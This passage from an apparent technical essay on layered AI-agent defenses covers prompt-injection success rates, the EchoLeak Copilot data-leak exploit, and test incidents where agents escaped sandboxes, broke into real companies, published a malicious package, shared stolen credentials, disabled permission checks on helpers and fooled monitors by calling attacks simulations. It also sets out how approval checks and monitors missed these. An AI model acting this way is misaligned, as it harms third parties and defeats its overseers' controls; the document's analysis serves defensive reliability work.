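| Opus 4.6, computer use, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| The same | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Mythos Preview, Gray Swan's agent test | 1 | 0.6% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| The same | 100 | 4.8% | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
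| Opus 4.8, coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Fable 5, coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's general injection test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5, the same | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5, browser use, 129 scenarios | | 0% | The Decoder |

The computer-use figures for Opus 4.6 are the most useful because they show what the outer layers added. The safeguards helped, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded 57.1% of the time, down from 78.6% without them. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the test may contain as few as 14 scenarios. The percentages match 8 and 11 out of 14, so the safeguards may have prevented a successful attack in three scenarios.

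The type of task mattered much more than the safeguards. Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in the coding test without any safeguards, but a company that chose it for that result and then let it operate a computer would have badly underestimated the risk of attack.

Later models do much better, but some of the figures are not comparable. Opus 4.8 has a higher rate in coding than the earlier Opus 4.6, 2.09% against 0%. A harder test is a more likely explanation than a weaker model. Anthropic does change its tests, and it bases the claim of improved robustness in its Sonnet 5 card partly on a new benchmark.

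Figures also lose their context when other writers repeat them. Some accounts report an attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in computer use of 8% for one attempt and 50% for unlimited attempts, while *Prompt Injection Robustness* gives about 14% for one attempt. Different safeguard settings might explain the gap. The same summary gives the single-attempt rate for Mythos Preview as 0.1% in its text and 0.6% in a chart caption.

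The low rates for Opus 5 do not show that stacking weak layers produces a strong defense. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who says that injection success drops to about zero when the company combines the model's training with detectors and Claude Code's automatic approval check. But Anthropic also reports that the model's own largest improvement over Opus 4.8 was in robustness to prompt injection. If the model resists nearly every attack, few attacks reach the outer layers, and the test provides little evidence of how well those layers work. Measuring their contribution would require attacks that the model doesn't stop.

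Comparable figures from other companies are scarce. Anthropic's card reports that Gemini models were the most vulnerable of 14 in the Gray Swan test that included Mythos Preview, with attack success rates of up to 75.6% after 100 attempts. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a newer Gemini model with the outside defenses switched off. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

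A model that resists attacks from outsiders can still weaken the defenses around it. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of those models' system card, reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task, for instance by overstating what the user had authorized. In fewer than 0.01% of cases, it started a helper agent with permission checks disabled, which removed a layer of defense from everything the helper did afterwards.

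### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. To exploit it, an outsider only had to send an email containing planted text. If the user later asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve that email, the text could make Copilot put private data into its answer in a way that sent the data out without the user clicking anything. Aim Security, which discovered the flaw, published its findings in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it. Microsoft said it knew of no affected customers.

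Several layers should have prevented this. A classifier checked for planted instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and the application loaded images only from approved addresses. The classifier missed the email, the link filter had a gap, and one approved address belonged to a service that could forward requests to other sites.

Each layer had a separate fault, and the researchers kept working until they had found a way past all of them. Copilot needed so many filters because of one design decision, which was to let it process an outsider's email together with private files and trigger requests to the outside. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. The list of approved addresses was a fixed rule and worked as written, but it permitted a destination that forwarded requests elsewhere.

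### One misconfiguration behind four incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for cases in which a Claude model might have reached the internet by mistake. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents, and the company found a fourth in August. All four occurred in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

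| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Mistook a real company for the fictional target with nearly the same name, and copied and deleted user data | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials that one of them leaked | The session timed out |
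| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over an outside machine and read one person's data | The model used up its token budget |

The table describes the most aggressive of the four Opus 4.7 runs.

Anthropic had left out the classifiers and monitors that protect its products because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. The only remaining safeguards were the isolated network and the models' own safety training, and the misconfiguration weakened both. It opened the network and made the prompt's statement about internet access false, which gave the models a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. Engineers would call this a common-cause failure, the kind the beta factor describes. Multiplying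 the network's failure rate by the models' would have badly underestimated the risk.

In the Opus 4.6 run, the model accidentally made its target unreachable, recognized that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but a second misconfiguration had disabled the abort command. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also looked for other machines.

One third-party safeguard did work. PyPI, the public registry where Mythos 5 published its package, automatically removed it within about an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them.

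Anthropic's explanation changed as it investigated further. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. It later concluded that the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized evidence of real systems in its written reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

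The researchers also replayed parts of the run with changes. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not clearly change its actions. A plain statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route.

A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was placed directly before the next action, but in only 40% when it was placed three turns earlier. Developers often rely on standing instructions as a layer of defense, and this result suggests that they can weaken over a long task.

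Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but not every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after staff deliberately gave it internet access. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

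### Replaying the incidents through the missing layers

In its July report, Anthropic stated that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior. It later tested this by running the records of the first three incidents through layers that had been absent:

| Layer | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for cyberattacks | Block the run | Block the run | Block the run |
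| Automatic approval check | Denies 66% of actions | Denies 55% | Denies 7% |
| Later review by a monitor model | Flags about 1%, so probably misses the incident | Flags about 50% during the attack | Flags the incident, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

The cyberattack classifiers did best, partly because they reacted to the instructions, which described an offensive exercise. When the researchers gave the classifiers only the models' actions, they still flagged more than 40% of turns in each run. But Anthropic can't use them in these tests, because they would also block the legitimate exercise.

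Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic approval classifier, did much better than the paid testers at stopping dangerous commands, but it blocked few of the internal research model's actions. Anthropic suggests this is because the run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the classifier has instructions not to block.

The monitor model missed the Mythos 5 incident because it received the agent's reasoning, which described everything as a simulation. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide an agent's explanations from its approval check. But in the internal model's case, the reasoning was the only part of the record that the monitor flagged, so hiding it would have removed the only warning, and neither version of the monitor would have caught both incidents.

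The false premise that this was only an exercise misled Mythos 5 and then the monitor that read its reasoning, and it may explain why the approval check allowed most of the internal model's actions. These layers have different jobs and run at different times, but they can still fail because of the same false premise. The approval check and the monitor failed on different incidents, so together they would have raised some alarm in all three.

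These results come from finished records, but a real denial would have changed what happened next. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after a denial. Mythos 5 often tried something similar, which the check also denied.

After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user what to do. If denials were independent, the probability that a given three consecutive actions would all be denied is 0.66³, or 29%, in the Mythos 5 run and 0.55³, or 17%, in the Opus 4.7 run. Both runs lasted more than 1,800 actions, so auto mode would almost certainly ask the user at some point. In the internal model's run, the probability is only 0.07³, or 0.03%. That run lasted more than 1,200 actions and would more probably reach auto mode's other limit, twenty denials in a session, which would take about 290 actions if the denials were evenly spread.

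Anthropic thinks an agent probably could not carry out such attacks without the user knowing. But users who know about an action may still approve it, as most of the paid testers did. Users might be more careful after a series of denials, but the study of paid testers did not measure this.

Anthropic also reports that its new monitors for sandbox escapes reliably catch all this behavior. It introduced the monitors after finding the first three incidents, so catching those cases is weaker evidence than catching new ones would be.

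### One exit for many agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for solutions to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI, like Anthropic, had left out its production safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

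The test environment had several layers of defense. Each agent worked in a sandbox without direct internet access, a security tool monitored the network, and agents could install software only through an internal package service. This service became the weak point because every agent had to reach it, many agents shared a login for it, and it was connected to the internet. Agents left each other messages there, and some found flaws that let them send internet requests through it. The agents' isolation from the internet and their isolation from each other therefore both failed at the package service. When OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent on July 9, the agent used the service to get around them.

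Fixing individual flaws did not stop agents from reaching the internet through this service. After the service broke down under the agents' activity on July 4, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the known weakness. Tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had found a new way to exchange messages and another flaw that let them reach the internet. After the intrusion, OpenAI removed the service from the environment. Mozilla similarly locked its shared templates instead of repairing each case.

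The agents also helped each other. One found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the rest. A developer who measures how often one isolated agent escapes will underestimate the danger from a group, because one agent's success can give many others the same access.

Safety training worked in some agents and failed in others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that called the intrusion "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Another agent hesitated over unauthorized access but proceeded when a third posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. An attack involving a group of agents can therefore succeed even if most of them refuse.

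The test itself contained what Reason would call a latent condition. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. These tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up, and that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to join the exchange.

### Alerts that did not stop the tests

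People at OpenAI noticed signs of trouble well before the intrusion:

- **Late May:** an internal team observed an agent exchanging messages through the package service and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **June 27:** a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
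- **July 5:** responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or its significance.
- **July 19:** another alert led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on July 16.

In these cases the monitoring layer detected the problem, but the response failed. If the miss rate counts every alert as a catch, the June 27 alert would count as a complete success. Yang's results had a similar weakness because they depended on what happened to actions that a judge sent to a human.

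OpenAI has estimated how well its missing layers would have worked. In its experiments, the production version of ChatGPT's software and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. An automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked. The company's current monitor, which examines the agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

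These estimates are encouraging, but OpenAI made them after the incident. It had used what it knew about the incident to make the monitors in its investigation better at detecting this kind of behavior. OpenAI gives no false alarm rates for the estimates, and a team that receives too many alerts may dismiss a real one. The June alert also shows that alerting staff isn't always enough. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

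The victim's own monitoring worked better. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model sorting security alerts helped detect the intrusion before anyone there knew who was behind it. The company then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack, which took hours instead of the days it would have expected.

Other companies' safeguards hindered that work. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The filters, a layer outside Hugging Face's stack, raised false alarms because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

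OpenAI concludes that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls. Its new design restricts network access at the sandbox and, separately, across the wider group of machines. Whether these two restrictions are independent will depend on which services both still allow agents to reach.

### Incidents without a denominator

Anthropic's July search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This figure is not an agent's failure rate. Many of the runs may have had no internet access, and without it their agents could not have caused this harm. The runs with access lacked the layers that protect Anthropic's products. The search also missed the records that contained the fourth incident.

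Anthropic later searched about 481 million records. An initial scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no further incidents of similar severity. This search is much stronger, but it depends on a model recognizing misbehavior by other models, some of them closely related to it.

Victims also fail to notice incidents. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic could reach in July had detected the intrusion. Anthropic began looking for incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face case. A company may have no reported incidents because its agents are safer or because it has not looked for any.

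Reports on blocked attacks are rarer still. If Google published how often Chrome's critic vetoed an action, and how many of those actions another layer would also have stopped, outsiders could begin to estimate how much the layers' misses overlap. Incident reports include only the cases that got through. They can reveal a common cause, as they did for the package service, but readers can't use them to tell a stack that stopped a thousand attacks from one that never faced any, because neither would produce an incident report.

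Outside reviewers can correct some of this selection if the company gives them enough access. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited their review to events between July 7 and July 13. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the alert on July 19. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers records from outside the period of Anthropic's incidents and lets employees share confidential information with the reviewers.

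## Measuring the reliability of a whole stack

Testing can show how many attacks a stack stops, which incident reports rarely do, because testers know how many attacks they tried. A developer could give the office assistant 300 emails with planted instructions and count how often the contract leaks. If it never leaks, the observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher.

### What a clean test run shows

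Suppose the stack fails on a fraction p of cases like those in the test, independently from one case to the next. The chance that n tests all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a stack passes all n tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the limit is about 1%. A stack that fails more often than that would pass all 300 tests less than one time in twenty. Supporting a rate of one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 4.7 million tests to support the same claim.

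Some statistical methods hide this uncertainty. A common way to calculate a margin of error is to resample the observed results many times, but if no attack succeeded, every resample will also show zero successes. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated attacks on chatbots, notes that this method gave a range of 0% to 0% in such a case, although the exact upper limit was 3.6%.

The rule also requires independent tests. The 720 failed attacks on Claude Opus 5 suggest an upper limit of about 0.4%, but they covered only 72 scenarios. If repeating a scenario nearly always gives the same result, the repeats add little information and the limit is closer to 3/72, or about 4%.

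Finally, the tests have to resemble real use, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it does with users. Models can often distinguish the two. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a detector based on GPT-5.2 to classify whether transcripts of that model's work came from tests. The detector labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

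### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. Airliners are commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this is not excessive, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But a billion hours is about 114,000 years, which is far too long for a test.

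Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone with no other knowledge of a program should conclude after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. If the program has a constant but unknown failure rate, their answer is

chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%.

Someone who starts with relevant knowledge can conclude more. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) had already given formulas for test runs without failures. These combine the results of random tests with information about how often each input occurs and prior assumptions about the program's failure rate. However, a short test adds little to those assumptions. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer who wants a median time to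 failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

Repairing faults as they appear also has diminishing returns. In the test record of one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time between the 40th and the 130th failure. Total testing time was 22 times the estimate at the 40th failure and 70 times the estimate at the 130th. Testing tends to find the most frequent faults first, so later repairs improve reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

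Computers have since become much faster, and developers can test many copies of an agent at once. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that simulation has made much longer tests feasible. They argue that the limit then becomes how far people can trust the test equipment and whatever decides whether each test passed. They also deny that their original paper set a fixed numerical ceiling, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. How much a test can establish depends on the system and the other evidence available.

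### What other evidence can add

A developer's track record is some evidence of how reliable its next stack will be. If a method has succeeded on all n earlier products, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance that it succeeds on the next as (n + 1)/(n + 2), assuming no other knowledge. A company whose last ten stacks all met their reliability target should expect the eleventh to meet it with probability 11/12, leaving about an 8% chance that it misses. Even this estimate assumes that the new stack is similar to the old ones, and nobody has a convincing way to measure similarity for software. A good record and a test without failures together justify more confidence than either alone, but in Littlewood and Strigini's analysis the gain is modest.

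Long testing supports a claim that failures are rare, whereas a proof or code review supports a claim that a particular fault is absent. The 2011 retrospective recommends keeping these claims separate and stating how likely it is that the fault is absent, since a proof can contain mistakes or fail to match the real system.

This distinction is useful for a stack that combines learned layers with a fixed rule. Suppose the learned layers miss 5% of attempts to email documents to outsiders, and the developer is 99% sure that the mail server's rule blocks every such message. If the developer is right, no attempt succeeds, and otherwise at most 5% do. The expected miss rate is therefore at most 0.01 × 5%, or 0.05%, however much the layers' misses overlap. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 6,000 tests without a miss. But the 99% is a judgment, and if an attacker finds a way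 to get past the learned layers every time, the expected miss rate could rise to 1%.

### From one attempt to many

A low failure rate per attempt offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then over k attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting through the stack, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A stack could therefore pass the 300 clean tests that support a 1% limit and still usually be defeated by a patient attacker. Rare failures also become likely in ordinary use when there are enough queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply would produce one a day on average if it answered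 a million queries daily.

Real attempts are not independent, because some goals are harder to reach than others. Suppose an attacker wants 100 different documents and makes 100 attempts at each. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the attacker should obtain about 63 documents. If one document is always obtainable and the other 99 never are, the attacker obtains one. The average success rate per attempt is 1% in both cases, so that rate alone is not enough to predict how many documents a persistent attacker will obtain.

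Applying the formula to each goal separately creates the opposite error. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used three attack methods on two chat models to try to obtain answers to 159 harmful requests. They made 100 attempts per request and tried to predict the result of 1,000. If all 100 attempts at a request fail, its estimated success rate is zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed. Predictions made this way were wrong by 12 percentage points on average and were usually too low.

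Feng and colleagues instead estimated how success rates vary across all the requests, using a flexible family of curves called the beta distribution. For large numbers of attempts, this gives

share unreached after N attempts = share unreached after n attempts × (n/N)^α

where α comes from the fitted curve and is larger when extra attempts help more. For example, if 40% of requests remain unreached after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% will remain after 1,000. This method cut the average error to 1.7 points. In one test, attacks reached 92.6% of requests after 1,000 attempts. The simple method had predicted 77.2% and the new one 89.4%.

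The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts, so a developer who compares only first attempts may prepare for the wrong attack. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters in a request succeeded less often than a specially trained attack model on the first attempt, but more often by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, random changes had succeeded on 93% of requests and the trained model on 75%.

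The formula may not hold for every attack. *Depth, Not Breadth* found that a single beta curve could not describe its data, in which some requests succeeded almost every time and many others very rarely. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows such a simple law. Feng and colleagues also assume that repeated attempts at the same request are independent. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than they predict, and an attacker will do much worse if the developer suspends their account after three blocked attempts.

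Testers should therefore report how attack success changes with attacker effort, ideally as a curve, as some developers' system cards already do in part. The number of attempts only partly measures effort. Google DeepMind's attack agents did better against Gemini 4 Argon with the same number of attempts when they ran on a newer model. A useful report would also state which model the attacker used, how much time and money the attack took, and what the attacker knew about the defense.

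### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Running millions of tests is expensive, especially when each one is a long agent session, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the rate of rare failures from fewer tests.

One approach extrapolates the risk of rare failures from a small test. A request that a model nearly always refuses may still produce a harmful answer once in a thousand tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured this probability for each request in a small test, fitted a line to the ten highest values on a suitable logarithmic scale, and extended the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, it used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time,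 and it was too low 34% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a test of the same size that produced no harmful answers would give no warning at all. The forecasts depend heavily on which requests happen to be in the small test, and the study did not cover attackers who adapt or changes in how people use a model.

Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model fails by making failures more common and then correcting for the increase. They create an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, collect its answers, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. If the unsafe version gives an answer a thousand times as often as the original, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, this method can estimate failure probabilities of about one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights,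 which outside testers of a commercial agent usually don't have.

Their results also show that the rate of harmful answers to one wording of a request is a poor guide to the rate for another wording. Llama-3.1-8B had roughly a one-in-eight-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases, none designed as an attack, the chance was 28%.

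A third approach estimates the probability of rare failures in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for prompts that produce somewhat extreme behavior, then use those prompts to find more extreme cases. If each of three stages has a 10% chance given the one before, the overall probability is 0.1%. The method needs only the model's replies, sometimes as few as 200. But its prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the researchers recommend using the results to compare models, not to estimate how often failures occur in use. They tested for overlong and repetitive answers, which are much easier to measure than harmful actions.

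Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often new models would misbehave after release, then compared the forecasts with the observed rates. To make the forecasts, they took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehavior. Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better overall than assuming the rates hadn't changed since the previous model. The forecast for one kind of misbehavior, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 instead of 35.2.

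Simulating an agent is harder because its tools must be simulated too. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools. At first, a detector mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code the agent had worked on, and other records, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. Even a perfect simulation can miss rare failures if it is too small. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

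These four methods can help find ordinary failures that a small test would miss, but none of them predicts how often an adaptive attacker would defeat a whole stack.

### Four ways to evaluate a combination

Published studies evaluate combinations of layers in four main ways, each of which depends on a different assumption.

| Method | What the tester does | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply separate results | Tests each layer alone and multiplies the miss rates | The layers miss cases independently |
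| Test all layers on the same cases | Records every layer's verdict on each case and counts joint misses | The cases represent real ones, nobody adapts to the stack, and no layer changes what another receives |
| Remove one layer at a time | Compares the full stack with versions that each lack one layer | A layer's contribution does not depend on which other layers are present |
| Attack the assembled stack | Lets attackers adapt to the complete system | The testers are as capable, informed and persistent as real attackers |

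Multiplying the layers' miss rates is the easiest method, but it assumes that the layers fail independently, which was false in most of the experiments that checked. The result is exact if the tester measures the second layer's miss rate only on cases that the first layer missed. But that requires running both layers on the same cases, so the tester might as well count the cases that both missed.

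A test on shared cases also lets the developer compare many designs at once. Verdicts from five layers are enough to calculate the joint miss rates of all 31 possible combinations without running anything again. But strong stacks produce very few joint misses, so estimates of their miss rates are imprecise. Yang's rules and four judges all missed the same 2 of 560 harmful actions, which is compatible with a true joint miss rate from about 0.04% to 1.3%.

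Removing a layer shows what it adds to a particular stack, but it may add a different amount to a stack with other layers. If two classifiers are identical, removing either one makes no difference, and a developer might wrongly conclude that both are useless. In a milder example from Yang's results, where requests for human review counted as catches, the rules stopped 3 additional harmful actions in each three-judge stack that included GPT-5.5, but 22 in the stack without it. Testers should therefore also try removing groups of layers.

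Only an attack on the assembled stack tests both how the layers interact and whether an attacker can exploit those interactions. However, the result applies only to attackers who are no more skilled than the testers.

A developer can combine these methods by testing all the layers on the same cases, discarding redundant layers, and then attacking the most promising stacks. Repeating the attack with some layers removed shows how much those layers contribute, provided the attacker can adapt to each smaller stack.

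### False alarms, new versions and unreliable graders

A low joint miss rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a stack could avoid missing any attacks by blocking everything. Even a small false alarm rate can be a serious problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains planted instructions, and a classifier catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless emails. Out of a million emails, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real. Staff may then start dismissing alarms, which weakens the stack without changing any layer's test results.

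False alarm rates also vary with the test cases. Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted their middle probe to block 1% of a set of 805 general instructions, but adding the probe caused refusals on far more than 1% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

Test results apply to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be a long period of use without failure. The same applies to retraining a classifier or changing the agent's instructions. If the model changes every month, a claim about the stack's reliability needs almost entirely new evidence each month. A provider may also change the model without notice, as Yang discovered. Evidence about a fixed-rule layer, such as code that checks an email's recipient, stays valid longer because a new model does not alter that code.

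Every measured failure rate depends on the grader that decides which results count as failures. If the grader detects only a fraction s of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after a clean run of n tests becomes about 3/(s × n). If it detects half, 300 clean tests support a limit of 2% instead of 1%. A grader that also wrongly reports one failure per thousand harmless results will produce about 1,000 false reports in a million tests, and a single real failure would be hard to find among them unless someone checks every report.

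In Feng and colleagues' tests, an attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 97.6% of requests according to one grader and 88.0% according to another. Graders may do worse at detecting deception. Williams and colleagues note that this often depends on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning, and future models may reason less openly.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It lets a developer combine test results with arguments about design. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (2009) recommends direct evidence of this kind over proof that the developer followed an approved process, because the safety claim then doesn't depend on whether the process works.

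A safety case for the office assistant might claim that planted text will cause a confidential document to leave the company at most once in a million tasks. The argument could have four parts:

- **Email:** the mail server refuses outside recipients. The evidence is a code review, tests of the server's settings and a check that no employee forwards mail automatically.
- **Web:** a proxy allows only approved sites. The evidence includes a review of each site, because an approved site might publish what visitors post.
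- **Remaining routes:** the learned layers stop most attempts that the rules allow. The evidence is an attack on the assembled stack, with a curve of success against effort.
- **Response:** staff suspend the assistant quickly after a serious alert. The evidence is the time they took in unannounced drills.

Writing the argument down exposes assumptions that a test result leaves out, and doubts about them can matter more than the result itself. Suppose the tests support a leak rate of one in 10,000, but the developer sees a 5% chance that they don't represent real attacks, in which case the rate could be 10%. The expected rate is then

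0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.5%

This is about fifty times the tested rate, and more tests of the same kind would hardly lower it.

One objection is that the 5% and the 10% are judgments. In their 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect think putting probabilities on design faults is infeasible and demanding them is a dangerous temptation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini answer that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone states it. As they argued in their 2004 paper on security, stating it also lets others challenge an expert's reasoning.

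This answer works best for comparisons, because a developer may be able to show that one stack is safer than another for any plausible values of the uncertain numbers. It is less convincing for an absolute claim such as one leak in a million tasks. In the example, halving the 5% nearly halves the expected rate, so a developer under pressure to release the assistant could reach almost any target by adjusting a number that nobody has measured. Reviewers should ask for evidence for the lower number, such as results from an attack on the live system by an outside team that did not help design the tests.
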